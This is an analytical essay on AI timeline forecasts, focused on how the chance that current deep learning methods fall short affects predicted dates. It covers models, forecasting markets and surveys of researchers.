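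Her main evidence was that machine learning had made substantial progress on abilities that evolution took a very long time to produce, such as recognising objects and controlling movement, with far less compute. By her estimate, training AlphaStar took less computation than all the nervous systems on Earth performed in one second of evolutionary history. If researchers needed as much compute as evolution did, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as a tiny jellyfish.

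This is good evidence that gradient descent is far more efficient than natural selection for some abilities. But researchers could easily collect examples or score the results for most of these abilities. People who doubt that current methods are enough usually point to other abilities, such as learning a new subject from little data, and according to Cotra, models had not yet clearly shown that they could do this.

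She also thought that researchers could run an evolution-like search with much less computation than natural evolution used. The number of worms alive at any time depends on how many the environment can support, rather than how many the search requires. Luck also has a large effect on whether an animal survives and reproduces, whereas researchers could test directly for the abilities they want. This argument depends on researchers being able to build environments rich enough to reward general intelligence, but not on the abilities of existing models. Cotra took such environments as given when she posed her question.

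Cotra's last argument was that experts who dismissed deep learning had little basis for confidence that it would fail with 10^41 FLOP of training compute. A run that size would be almost twenty orders of magnitude larger than anything affordable at the time. It could train a model more than 100 million times as large as those of 2020, on far more data than past trends would call for, and the experts were seldom thinking about anything that big. This is a reasonable objection to someone who gives failure a 95% chance. It does much less to show why failure should get 10% instead of 30 or 40%, because if nobody can judge a run that large, nobody has much basis for confidence that it would succeed either.

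### What happens to the last 10%

If none of the six hypotheses is right, the framework gives no estimate of how much compute TAI would take. Cotra drew an arbitrary distribution on the chart to represent these cases, but its position does not affect the dates. For the timeline, she made the "somewhat conservative" assumption that TAI does not arrive this century in these cases. Her model therefore gives no separate date for TAI that requires a new insight, and initially counts that possibility as part of the probability of no TAI this century.

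In Part 4 of the report, where Cotra calculates the dates, she relaxes this assumption to allow for breakthroughs. She told Filan that the weight on "none of these" starts at 10% in 2020 and falls to 3% by 2100. The model divides the freed probability among the six hypotheses in proportion to their weights.

This is a limited way to represent a new insight. It implies that after a breakthrough, TAI takes about as much compute as it would have in any other case, so the developer may still have to wait decades to afford it. The insight can't make TAI cheap. Cotra mentioned an alternative in which the weights themselves would change, so that the lifetime hypothesis might go from 5% in 2020 to 50% by 2080 as researchers worked out how to learn as efficiently as a child. She left this out because she would have had to make up the rate of change, and because she didn't think it was an important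 part of the story. In her view breakthroughs might bring TAI forward, but TAI did not depend on them. (Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of the report, expected a new paradigm to make the whole calculation irrelevant.)

### The effect on the published curve

Cotra made further assumptions to get from compute to the published curve, which has a median of 2052. In Epoch AI's summary, she assumed that the required compute halves roughly every two to three years, that the price of compute halves about every two and a half years, and that spending on the largest training run rises until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the largest economy.

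The model leaves a 22% probability that TAI does not arrive by 2100. Only about 3 points of this are for "none of these". The other 19 come from cases in which one of the six hypotheses is right but nobody can yet afford the training run. Most of the 22% therefore reflects the cost of training rather than the failure of current methods, which Cotra's 10% covers.

One can estimate the effect of other weights by dividing each year's published figure by the total weight on the six hypotheses that year, then multiplying by a new total. The table assumes that the weight on "none of these" declines evenly in Cotra's version and stays constant in the others.

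| Weight on "none of these" | TAI by 2031 | TAI by 2052 | TAI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, falling to 3% (published) | 10% | 50% | 78% |
| 10% throughout | 10% | 49% | 72% |
| 25% throughout | 8% | 40% | 60% |
| 50% throughout | 5% | 27% | 40% |

Cotra tried the 10% version in her spreadsheet during the interview with Filan and got about 70% by 2100, close to the figure here. The curve became almost flat after 2080. Allowing for breakthroughs thus adds several points by the end of the century but hardly changes the median. At 25%, which Cotra thought defensible, the median moves well past 2052, and at 50% it does not fall within this century.

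The model is of little use to a much more sceptical reader. Cotra told Filan that if someone sees only a 10% chance that any amount of compute in the biological range would be enough, the model caps their probability of TAI this century at 10%, whatever happens to chip prices.

Steady algorithmic progress had a larger effect on the early part of the curve. Without it, the probability of TAI by 2036 fell from about 20% to 12%, and the probability by 2100 fell to 60%. Cotra's assumption about algorithmic progress was also the one that proved furthest off. According to Astral Codex Ten, she had assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, but they improved by about 200%. By 2022, Cotra had brought her own median forward to 2040.

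### Running the model with other forecasters' inputs

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made predictions about global catastrophes and the trends behind them. Some questions matched inputs to Cotra's model. Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, replaced Cotra's values for those inputs with the superforecasters' median answers.

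| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Compute per dollar | 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP in 2025 | 7 × 10^17 FLOP in 2024 |
| Time for the price of compute to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Compute cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Time for that spending to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Time for the required compute to halve | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

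With these inputs, the probability that TAI is affordable falls to about 20% by 2050, 35% by 2070 and 60% by 2100, with a median of around 2090. The slower growth in spending made the most difference. The superforecasters were more optimistic than Cotra about algorithms, but their question covered only image recognition up to 2030, so the two figures are not very comparable.

Hadshar kept Cotra's whole distribution over how much compute TAI would take, including the 10% weight on "none of these", because the tournament had no question about it. The later median therefore reflects different views about budgets, prices and algorithms, and adds no information about whether current methods are enough. If the 10% also declines to 3% by 2100, as before, the new-insight branch accounts for only about 3 of the 40 percentage points of probability that TAI has not arrived by then.

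The results were also sensitive to the superforecasters' uncertainty. The median date is about 2065 with the most aggressive inputs from their range and after 2100 with the most conservative. Some of the inputs were out of date almost immediately. By July 2023, a training run had cost more than the $35 million the superforecasters expected the largest one to cost by the end of 2024.

The superforecasters thought TAI was much less likely than the model implied. In a survey at the end of the tournament, their median probability of TAI by 2070 was 3.75%, compared with the 35% that the model gives with their own inputs. Hadshar notes that they would probably have rejected some of the model's assumptions, including the compute distribution. The survey also defined TAI as a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15%, and the same people gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. Part of the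 gap must therefore come from doubt that even human-level AI would make the economy grow that fast, rather than from doubts about deep learning.

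## Other forecasts that give the question its own branch, and models that leave it out

Cotra gave a 10% weight to the possibility that current methods will fail, which hardly changed her median forecast. Other forecasters account for this possibility elsewhere in their calculations, or leave it out and adjust the result by hand. Where they include it can affect the forecast date more than the probability they assign to it.

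### Two branches

In the December 2023 essay *Will scaling work?*, Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, gave a 70% chance that scaling, together with better algorithms and hardware, would lead to AGI by 2040. By AGI he meant, roughly, AI that can automate most cognitive work. He gave the other 30% to the possibility that the sceptics are right, and that neither large language models nor anything much like them will lead to AGI.

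Most of the essay is a debate between two invented characters, who argue mainly about data. The sceptic estimates that training a model able to write a scientific paper would take about 10^35 FLOP. That is nine orders of magnitude more than the largest models of 2023 had used, and would need 100,000 times as much training data as seems to exist. Models might generate their own data, as DeepMind's AlphaGo did by playing Go against itself, but there is usually no test for a new piece of reasoning equivalent to winning a game of Go. The sceptic also doubts that a new architecture could make up for the missing data, since it would have to improve data efficiency by more than transformers did over LSTMs.

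The believer replies that performance has improved predictably over eight orders of magnitude of compute, and that developers could scale up GPT-4 another 10,000-fold before the cost reached 1% of world GDP. The believer adds that researchers had barely had time to try training models this good on data the models generate themselves. Once a model solves a hard problem one time in a hundred, in the believer's view, developers can reward the successful attempt, and the success rate should climb.

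Patel thought it fairly clear that enough scaling would produce transformative AI in principle. He was less sure that anyone could get enough data, or that the benchmarks on which models kept improving measured general ability. His 30% therefore includes the chance that data runs short as well as the chance that a new idea is needed. Developers have since made the believer's method work in mathematics and programming, so someone who shared Patel's reasons in 2023 has reason to lower the figure.

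Patel's two branches add up to 100%, but neither covers the possibility that scaling works and takes until 2045.

Patel's median depends only on the first branch. If that branch's 70 percentage points were spread evenly from 2024 to 2040, the probability of AGI would reach 50% early in 2036. With 60 points it would reach 50% early in 2038, and with 50 points at the end of 2040. With fewer than 50, the median would fall in the second branch, which has no dates because Patel wrote only that the path to AGI would be much longer. His 75th and 90th percentiles fall in that branch even with 70 points in the first, so they have no dates either.

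A single probability is harder to interpret. The description of a Limitless Podcast episode gives Patel's chance of AGI by 2040 as 60%, with no separate branch for whether current methods are enough. The difference from 70% could come from more doubt that they are enough or from an expectation of slower progress with them.

The machine learning researcher Alex Irpan (2024) also built a forecast around the hypothesis that scaling is enough. He defined AGI as AI that matches or exceeds people at 95% or more of economically valuable work. Between 2020 and January 2024, he moved his 10% date from 2035 to 2028 but kept his median at 2045 and his 90% date at 2070. Giving more weight to scaling would normally have moved his median earlier too. He seems more likely to have decided that scaling could work sooner if it works at all, though the percentiles alone aren't enough to tell.

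### A factor in a product

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, list ten things that must all happen, starting with the invention of suitable algorithms. They wrote the paper for an essay contest whose organisers defined AGI as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders set that cost at $25 an hour and assumed that the machines must already be in use on a large scale by 2043. This target is stricter than the usual definition of AGI, partly because it includes physical work.

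| Step, if all the earlier ones succeed | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AGIs can learn faster than people do | 40% | 24% |
| Running an AGI costs less than $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows enough | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
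| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 0.42% |
| Depressions do not derail progress | 95% | 0.40% |

For the first step, they looked at four tasks that should be much easier than AGI. Robots still walked worse than insects. The OpenWorm project had a complete map of a nematode's 302 neurons, but after a decade its simulated worm could not crawl or eat. Of 31 predictions about self-driving cars, going back to 1940, 27 had proved too optimistic and the other four were not yet due. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said people should stop training radiologists, but seven years later there was a shortage of them.

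Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concluded that something fundamental was missing, though they could not say what it was or whether it was one thing or several. They still estimated a 60% probability, because researchers had invented the transformer and other important methods within the first decade of training networks on graphics chips, and twenty years remained.

Some of this evidence bears on other steps. A developer of radiology software whom they quote blames hospitals that lock up their data, strict regulation, and the time radiologists spend talking to other doctors. None of these shows that an algorithm is missing. They attribute the slow progress of self-driving cars partly to the cost of practising on real roads, and real-world practice is also the problem in their second step. People learn most skills by trial and error, and faster computers can't speed this up much when each attempt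 happens in the real world. An AI chef that bakes a hundred soufflés one after another can't learn from them any faster than a person can. A forecaster who counts this slow practice against both steps lowers the overall probability twice for the same reason.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think that transformative AGI by 2043 would require something new, so their probability that current methods are enough, p, is close to zero. Their 60% is the chance that someone finds the new thing in time. More generally, if q is the chance that someone finds a missing insight by the deadline, the first step has a probability of p + (1 − p) × q. A forecaster who gives current methods a 50% chance of being enough, and a missing insight a 20% chance of being found by 2043, would also enter 60%. The two forecasts would match for 2043, but the second would give more probability to early dates, when nobody has had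 time to invent anything.

The question has little effect on this estimate. Raising the probability of the first step to 100% changes the result from 0.4% to about 0.7%, and raising the second to 100% as well gives 1.7%. The low probability on cost lowers the estimate far more. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think the brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP per second, five or six orders of magnitude more than Cotra's median estimate, and that a human-level AGI might cost $1 million an hour to run on 2023 hardware. They expected hardware to become at most about 100 times more efficient within 15 years. They also argue that transformative AGI is rather likely by 2100, so very little of the remaining 99.6% reflects doubt that it will ever arrive.

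They admit that almost any product of ten probabilities comes out low. One danger is that the steps are correlated. If two steps each have a 50% chance of success, the chance that both succeed is 25% if they are independent, but 50% if they always succeed or fail together. Multiplication is still correct if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded, but people tend to forget this and picture today's world at every step.

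Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that they did condition on the earlier steps. They assumed that a world on track for AGI would build chip factories and power plants far faster than today's world. They also gave that world a higher risk of war and regulation, so conditioning lowered some of their estimates. They say they kept the steps general enough to cover alternative routes to AGI.

This answers the logical objection, but their examples of conditioning leave out how much compute AGI needs. Researchers can run more experiments on designs that need little compute, so if they have found the algorithms by 2043, AGI probably needs less compute than expected. That would make it more likely both that the cost target is met and that enough chips are produced. Raising the probabilities to 50% for cost and 80% for chips and power increases the product about fivefold, to 2.2%. This is still well below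 the contest judges' own estimates, which ranged from about 10% to about 45%, so correlation between these steps can explain only part of the gap.

### A trillion times more compute

*Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021), by Kokotajlo, who later led the work on *AI 2027*, asked how much AI methods could do with a fixed amount of compute, rather than which methods are enough. It asked how likely TAI would have been to appear by the end of 2020 if every computer had become a trillion times faster in 2016, with memory and bandwidth to match. This was a vivid way to ask whether training TAI with the ideas of 2020 would take 10^35 FLOP or less.

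He sketched five projects that such a budget would allow. The first makes AlphaStar ten million times larger, about the size of a human brain, and trains it on the 30,000 games in an online shop and perhaps on the text of the internet. The second trains a successor to GPT-3 with 10^17 parameters, links copies of it into bureaucracies that divide up tasks, and breeds the bureaucracies that perform best. The third reruns evolution in a simulated world, and would have to use about a million times less compute than Cotra's estimate of 10^41 FLOP. The fourth uses an automated search to design machines inside very detailed simulations. The fifth starts from a scan of a human brain, fills in the missing details at random, and keeps adjusting the simulated neurons until the result behaves intelligently.

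Kokotajlo thought each of the five would probably produce something transformative, and could not describe a plausible world in which they all failed. He arrived at 99% by his own reasoning, then lowered it to 90% to allow for unknowns and other people's judgement. He read Cotra's distribution as implying about 50%.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiply the probabilities of steps that must all succeed, whereas here one successful project is enough. Five independent projects with a 40% chance each would give a 92% chance of at least one success. Correlation between the projects makes this estimate too optimistic. If there is a 30% chance that all the projects lack the same necessary ingredient, the chance of at least one success can't exceed 70%, however many projects are counted.

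The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, commenting on the essay, used the example of the nematode, which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders would later cite. He argued that if people could get intelligence by adjusting a simulated brain, they should already have a working simulated worm. He estimated that testing 100 generations of 100 simulated worms for a day each would take about 3 × 10^17 FLOP and cost $3. Kokotajlo answered that worms may be harder to simulate per neuron, because their genes can specify each of their 302 neurons individually, which human genes can't do for a whole brain. Shah replied that even if worms were a hundred times harder, the cost would be only $300.

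The worm counts against only one of the five projects, the one Kokotajlo already considered least likely to work (though still more likely than not). Shah's more general reason, which he took from Cotra's report, is that matching a resource-intensive product of evolution with the technology of the time could take more than twelve extra orders of magnitude. This affects more of the projects. Kokotajlo later added that language models might stop improving steadily with scale. He put the chance of this within six orders of magnitude at perhaps 20%, and thought it would probably make the language model project fail.

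Kokotajlo calculated that someone who gives an 80% probability that current methods are enough should have a median around 2040 instead of 2050. He multiplied Cotra's probabilities for every amount of compute below 10^35 FLOP by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6. Her curve reaches 30% a little after 2040, and multiplying that by 1.6 gives 48%, so the median moves to about that year. With his own probability of 90%, the median would be the year her curve reaches 28%.

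This calculation assumes that the extra probability spreads over the whole range below 10^35 in proportion to what is already there. The projects give little support for that, since most of them use between a tenth and all of the budget. Someone who found them convincing, and had no other reason for optimism, could put all the extra probability just below 10^35, which would change the curve little before about 2050 and hardly move the median. Kokotajlo instead expected that people who answer 80% would also think much smaller amounts likely to be enough. The thought experiment measures only the total probability below 10^35, and the date depends on how that probability is distributed.

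### Models without a branch

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland worked on, extrapolates from trends and has no separate branch for the possibility that current methods fall short. Its first milestone is the automated coder, an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using it for coding. In the December 2025 version, the predicted date of this milestone depends on METR's measurements of time horizon, which is the length of coding tasks AI can do, measured by how long they take people.

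Such an extrapolation assumes that researchers will keep finding ideas about as useful as the recent ones, because the past trend includes the gains from new ideas, such as the methods behind reasoning models. This is not quite the same as assuming that today's methods are enough, but it still leaves out the possibility that the next necessary idea is much harder to find.

Lifland adjusted the model's output by hand to account for this kind of uncertainty. With his settings, the model's median for the automated coder was late 2030 and its 90th percentile was 2062. He moved these to mid 2032 and 2085 in his "all-things-considered" forecast. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* uses that term for a forecast of what will actually happen, including such adjustments.

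Lifland gave two main reasons. First, the model probably has unnoticed limitations and mistakes, and on balance he expects them to have made its dates too early. Second, data may be a tighter bottleneck than the model allows, especially where developers can't rely on synthetic data. This second reason is close to the worry of Patel's sceptic. Lifland doesn't mention a missing paradigm in either reason, though the first is broad enough to include one. Experience also supported a later date. The team's previous model had a median of December 2028 for a similar milestone, which Lifland had moved to 2030, and he later thought that 2030 looked closer to the truth.

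His median moved by about a year and a half and his 90th percentile by 23 years. A small new-insight branch would have a similar effect. If a forecaster gave the model 95% weight and assumed that nothing arrived for many decades in the other 5%, the median would be the year the model's curve reaches 52.6%, and the 90th percentile would be the year it reaches 94.7%. On a curve with a long tail, this moves the median only slightly but can delay the 90th percentile by decades. But a forecaster who thinks everything will take 30 to 60% longer than the model predicts would get much the same dates without believing that anything is missing.

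By the following spring, the AI Futures Project had moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid 2028. Three months of new evidence had also moved Lifland's median earlier by a similar amount, which roughly cancelled the delay from his correction.

In December, Kokotajlo had widened the distribution on both sides, leaving a 6% chance of no AGI even by 2050. He also wondered whether to represent new paradigms as a yearly chance of changing the slope of the trend. If that chance were 10%, there would be a 41% chance of at least one change within five years. The model would then include the question, but someone would still have to estimate how often paradigms change and whether each change speeds up progress.

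The model's tail is unreliable for another reason. In a footnote to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a second version of the announcement, the team suggests guessing that a trend will continue for about as long as it already has, and says it would not confidently extrapolate this one for thirty years. The simulations still run into the 2050s and beyond, so Lifland's unadjusted 90th percentile of 2062 comes from the part of the curve the team trusts least.

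The assumed shape of the trend also matters a great deal. Kokotajlo prefers a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon comes faster than the last. When he replaced it with an ordinary exponential and kept his other settings, his forecast for the automated coder moved five years later, to 2034. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note by Thomas Kwa, reports that changing this one parameter could move the date from 2028 to 2049. A forecaster who doubts current methods could choose a slower curve for that reason, and readers could not tell from the result whether the choice reflected that doubt or an opinion about how time horizons grow.

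Kwa's model leaves out time horizons and has 8 parameters instead of 33. It assumes the efficiency of AI software was improving fivefold a year in January 2026. It also assumes the share of AI research that machines can do rises along an S-shaped curve as efficiency and compute grow. In the median simulation, machines do more than 99% of AI research by 2032. Kwa thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless people deliberately slow AI down or progress "hits a wall".

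Kwa uses "wall" to mean something like the growth of compute and staff slowing around 2030, no architectural breakthroughs, and companies finding nothing new to spend their resources on that improves performance. This describes a branch where new insights are needed, but he gives it no probability. The branch is also narrow, because it requires all three to happen together. Kwa notes that developers have already scaled up several stages of training and use, and that scaling up one or two more could keep progress going. His model gives dates after 2036 only when two parameters are both set quite pessimistically, so its range of dates is little evidence of how likely a wall is.

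Others have described the branch in words. CFG's *Advanced AI possible futures* includes a scenario in which developers run out of good data, synthetic data proves costly and ineffective, and AI agents keep losing track of long tasks. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* lists fundamental limits to the paradigm among the things that could delay AGI. Epoch AI partly avoids the problem by stating that the predictions of GATE, its model of how automation and investment reinforce each other, are not its own forecasts.

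In mid-2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Brendan Halstead turned the AI Futures Model into a mixture of three ways of estimating how capable an automated coder must be (*Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, 2026). One uses time horizons, another uses the revenue of the leading AI company, and the third, which gets the most weight, uses the speed-up that programmers get from AI. The three differ in which measurement they extrapolate, but all assume that the underlying progress continues. Kokotajlo's three estimates came out at nearly the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. Their agreement gives some protection against an error in any one measurement, but a stall in progress would make all three wrong.

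Halstead thought the combined forecast was too confident. With his settings, the model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, and he lowered these to 60% and 80%. He would have got about the same figures by giving the model a weight of 86 to 89% and assuming that no automated coder arrives by 2035 in the remaining cases. But he did not say how much of the reduction came from each of his reasons, which included unknown unknowns and the possibility that alignment problems would hold back automation. A reader who thinks there is a 30% chance that current methods will fall short therefore can't tell how much of that doubt Halstead's lower figures already include.

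## Forecasting platforms and surveys of researchers

Halstead's lowered figures combine several kinds of doubt, as most individual forecasts do. Another approach is to ask many people one narrow question about methods, but two of the best-known results seem to contradict each other. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, the median forecaster gave a 95% chance that the first AGI will be based on deep learning. In a survey published a few months later, 76% of respondents, most of them AI researchers, thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI.

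### How a platform makes the question resolvable

A forecasting platform needs questions that resolve, meaning that someone can eventually determine the right answer. The question of whether current methods are enough is hard to resolve, because reaching AGI with new methods would not show that the old ones were insufficient. Question writers therefore ask about something observable, such as what kind of system the first AGI is, whether progress slows down, or which network design leads the benchmarks in a given year. They also have to decide who judges the outcome and when.

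On Metaculus, each forecaster enters a probability, and the site displays the median as the community prediction. On Manifold, people trade shares using play money. A "yes" share pays one unit if the answer is yes, so someone who thinks the chance is 40% has a reason to buy at 0.23. Buying raises the price, which people read as the market's probability.

### Will the first AGI be based on deep learning?

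Barnett's question on Metaculus is the best known of the platform questions. In October 2024 it had 267 forecasters, with a median of 95% and a mean of 84.8%. By mid-November the mean had risen to 85.1%, while the median and the number of forecasters were unchanged.

The chance that the first AGI will be based on something other than deep learning is 5% by the forecasters' median and about 15% by their mean, three times as high. At least half the forecasters gave deep learning a probability of 95% or more, so the lower half must have averaged about 70% to 75% for the whole group to average 84.8%.

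Very different sets of answers could produce these figures. If 85% of the forecasters answered 95% and the other 15% answered 27%, the median would be 95% and the mean 84.8%, with a small minority rejecting what nearly everyone else takes for granted. The mean would be the same if mild doubt were common, with the upper half averaging 97% and the lower half about 73%. The median is the better summary if the low answers are careless or a form of protest, but the mean is better if the people who gave them know something the others don't.

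The figure also depends on what forecasters mean by AGI. One of Metaculus' own definitions requires a single system that can, among other things, pass a Turing test and get at least 90% on a test of working out which noun a pronoun refers to. A typical college-educated person would find all its tasks easy. Metaculus has a stricter definition too, but Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* had a price of 76%, which means that traders expected a system to meet the stricter definition without being general enough for the market's creator to call it AGI. (Only seven people had traded.)

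AI will probably reach an easier target sooner, which leaves less time for another method to replace deep learning. Someone with such a target in mind could answer 95% and still believe that AI able to do nearly all cognitive work will need a new insight.

Forecasters were much less confident that progress would speed up. Next to Barnett's question, Metaculus listed a related one on whether architectures derived from the transformer would accelerate progress in deep learning. Forecasters put the probability at 32% in October 2024 and 30% in November. The two forecasts are compatible, since deep learning could reach AGI without progress speeding up.

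### How many insights are missing?

*AGI Predictions* (2020), the post on the forum LessWrong whose readers debated how big an insight has to be, came closer to asking whether current methods are enough. Readers could give a probability to each of three outcomes: AGI from deep learning with small variations, AGI after one to three more insights on a similar level to deep learning, and AGI only after more than three such insights. The post's example of the first outcome was a later GPT model combined with reinforcement learning and scaling, which fairly describes the reasoning models that developers began to release in 2024.

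The first two questions were whether "we" would get AGI in these ways, so the answers also depend on whether AGI arrives at all. Under the post's instructions, readers' three probabilities could therefore add up to less than 100%, but not more. Someone who sees an 80% chance that AGI ever arrives, and a 70% chance that small variations will be enough if it does, should answer 56%. Treating that 56% as their probability that small variations are enough would make them look more sceptical of deep learning than they are.

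Other questions on the list distinguished between two reasons why scaling might stop helping before AGI. Developers might be unable to continue, because they run out of compute or data or can't make the models any larger, or they might continue and find that the models no longer improve. Patel's 30% for the sceptics covers both, but running out of compute would not show that the methods were insufficient.

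The post gave no procedure for deciding who was right, and called the second and third outcomes "self-explanatory". Readers could also see other people's names and answers before giving their own. One commenter suggested hiding the votes until people had answered, and another mentioned trying not to be too influenced by them this time. Two hundred answers given this way might contain much less information than the same number of independent answers.

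The comments also show how rough the individual numbers were. One reader noticed that four questions about the risk of catastrophe were mathematically linked. Their answers to three of them implied 47.6% for the fourth, but their intuitive answer was 41%. Another reader, challenged on a surprising pair of answers, replied that they were quick and intuitive and could easily contain a silly mistake. A third had misread a question and changed the answer. Since one person's answers can be inconsistent by six or seven points, small differences between people's answers to the deep learning questions don't mean much.

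### Markets on whether deep learning hit a wall

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz set up one of the larger Manifold markets on whether progress would stall, *By EOY 2026, will it seem as if deep learning hit a wall*. To count, deep learning had to hit the wall before the end of 2025. The market had 164 traders and a price of 23% in September 2024. Mowshowitz defined hitting a wall as a great slowdown in the growth of underlying capabilities compared with 2021 to 2023, regardless of AI's economic effects. He resolves the market by his own reading of consensus opinion, with a poll if necessary.

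The traders argued about the definition of a wall. One asked how much more each small gain would have to cost before it counted as one. Another pointed out that models could keep improving steadily, but more slowly, and still meet Mowshowitz's definition. Someone replied that they would call this diminishing returns, not a wall. One trader who bet on a wall argued that developers had already used the best text on the internet and would get less and less from the rest, but conceded that better algorithms might make up for it.

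The market's 23% does not imply a 77% chance that current methods are enough, because progress could slow greatly and still reach AGI, or continue at full speed until 2026 and stop short a few years later. The market still provides some evidence. For example, a forecaster might start with a 50% probability that current methods are enough, and expect a slowdown by the end of 2025 with a probability of 15% if they are enough and 40% if they are not. A slowdown would then lower the forecaster's 50% to 27%, and the absence of one would raise it to 59%.

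Small changes in the price mean little, since a single purchase of 100 units of play money once moved it from 31% to 36%.

A smaller Manifold market, *In 2026, will it be apparent deep learning hit a non-transient wall*, had nine traders and a price of 21% in December 2025, but its resolution rule contradicts its title. Its creator promised to compare the best models of 2026 with those of 2025 and to resolve the market to "no" if there had been no significant progress, and otherwise to "yes". A lack of progress would be a reason to think there was a wall, so it should have counted towards "yes". The price implies a 21% chance of a wall if traders went by the title, as they presumably did, but a 79% chance of no significant progress in 2026 if they went by the rule. The rule also covers the wrong period, since the title asks about a wall between 2023 and 2025.

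The prediction markets on whether transformers will still lead language benchmarks in 2027 are clearer but even less relevant to whether current methods are enough for transformative AI.

### Why accuracy earns so little

Prediction markets work best when someone who spots a mistake can profit from correcting it, which is difficult when the answer may be decades away. Suppose a real-money market puts the chance that the first AGI will be based on deep learning at 95%, and AGI is twenty years away. A trader who is 99% sure would pay 95 cents for a share they value at 99 cents. They would expect to make about 4% in total, or 0.2% a year, and would do better with a savings account. A trader who thought the chance was only 90% could pay 5 cents for a "no" share they value at 10 cents. They would expect to double their money, but that is only 3.5% a year. The price could therefore stay several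 points too high or too low.

Metaculus awards points instead of money, and its forecasters won't learn how well they did on Barnett's question until AGI exists. The market on whether Metaculus' definition of AGI is too weak closes in the year 3000.

To reward forecasters before long-run questions resolve, the organisers of the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) used reciprocal scoring, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*. This method rewards people for correctly predicting the answers of another group of skilled forecasters, which gives them a reason to think hard about a question that will not resolve for decades. But if everyone shares the same mistaken assumption about deep learning, those who go along with it will get the best scores. The tournament also ended without full agreement, with a median date for advanced AI of 2060 among superforecasters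 and 2046 among experts.

Researchers can also ask experts about an earlier achievement that people think current methods can't reach. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a recurring survey in which experts give probabilities and explain their reasoning. The median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize.

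People with high forecasts on this question mostly thought that incremental improvements to language models would be enough, especially with specialised tools and human collaborators. Those with low forecasts often argued that language models fundamentally couldn't do it, and several thought it would take entirely new architectures. Forecasters also disagreed about how much help would count as substantial.

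If language models solve one of these problems without a new architecture, that would be strong evidence against the doubters' view of mathematics. It would be weaker evidence about AGI, because computers can check proofs but not most of the work people do.

Murphy and colleagues also found that, across all questions, about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty, neither of which a median shows.

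### Surveys of researchers

Survey questions can address directly whether current methods are enough, because nobody has to determine later which answer was right. For *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with language, in May and June 2022, about six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They asked the researchers whether they agreed that scaling up established techniques, with any compute and data that could come to exist this century, would be enough to solve practically any important real-world problem in NLP.

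A large majority disagreed. The statement is specific about methods and resources, but a single important problem that needed something else would make it false, so a respondent could think that scaling would solve nearly everything and still disagree. A narrow majority of the same respondents regarded recent large models as significant steps towards AGI.

The respondents disagreed about what was missing. They split almost evenly on whether some problems would need explicit representations of linguistic structure, and also on whether some would need strong built-in assumptions designed by experts. So some respondents must have thought that scaling would fall short without accepting both of these remedies.

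Michael and colleagues also asked respondents to guess how many of their peers would agree with each statement. Respondents greatly overestimated how many would say that scaling was enough. Researchers who judged opinion from conversations and social media would therefore have got the wrong impression, and an outside forecaster relying on the same sources might too.

The results cover 327 people who had published at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years, about 5% of those who qualified. Researchers in the United States made up 58% of the sample but 35% of the members of the field's main professional association, while researchers in China made up 3% of the sample and 9% of the members. Michael and colleagues suspected this was largely because they had recruited through Twitter and their own networks.

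The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) brought together 24 experienced researchers to write a report on the future of the field, and surveyed its wider community on the same topics. Of those who answered the question about AGI, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce it. About 20% of the survey's 475 respondents were students. Two thirds gave a university as their main affiliation and 19% worked in corporate research, so most were not at the companies that train the largest models.

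Respondents also chose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% chose reasoning, and 31% chose embodied AI (robots and other systems that act in the physical world). If AGI attracted as many people as reasoning did, the 76% would represent about 200 people. AAAI warns of self-selection in the embodied AI results, where three quarters agreed that embodiment was important for the future of AI research. People with strong opinions about AGI may also have been more inclined to answer the questions about it.

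The panel's chapters leave the question more open than the 76% suggests. The chapter on reasoning lists as an open question whether AGI will require breakthroughs beyond both language models and older symbolic methods, which use explicit rules and logic. According to the chapter on embodied AI, no intrinsic obstacle to robots with human-level abilities is apparent so far, and researchers may already have some or even most of the necessary building blocks.

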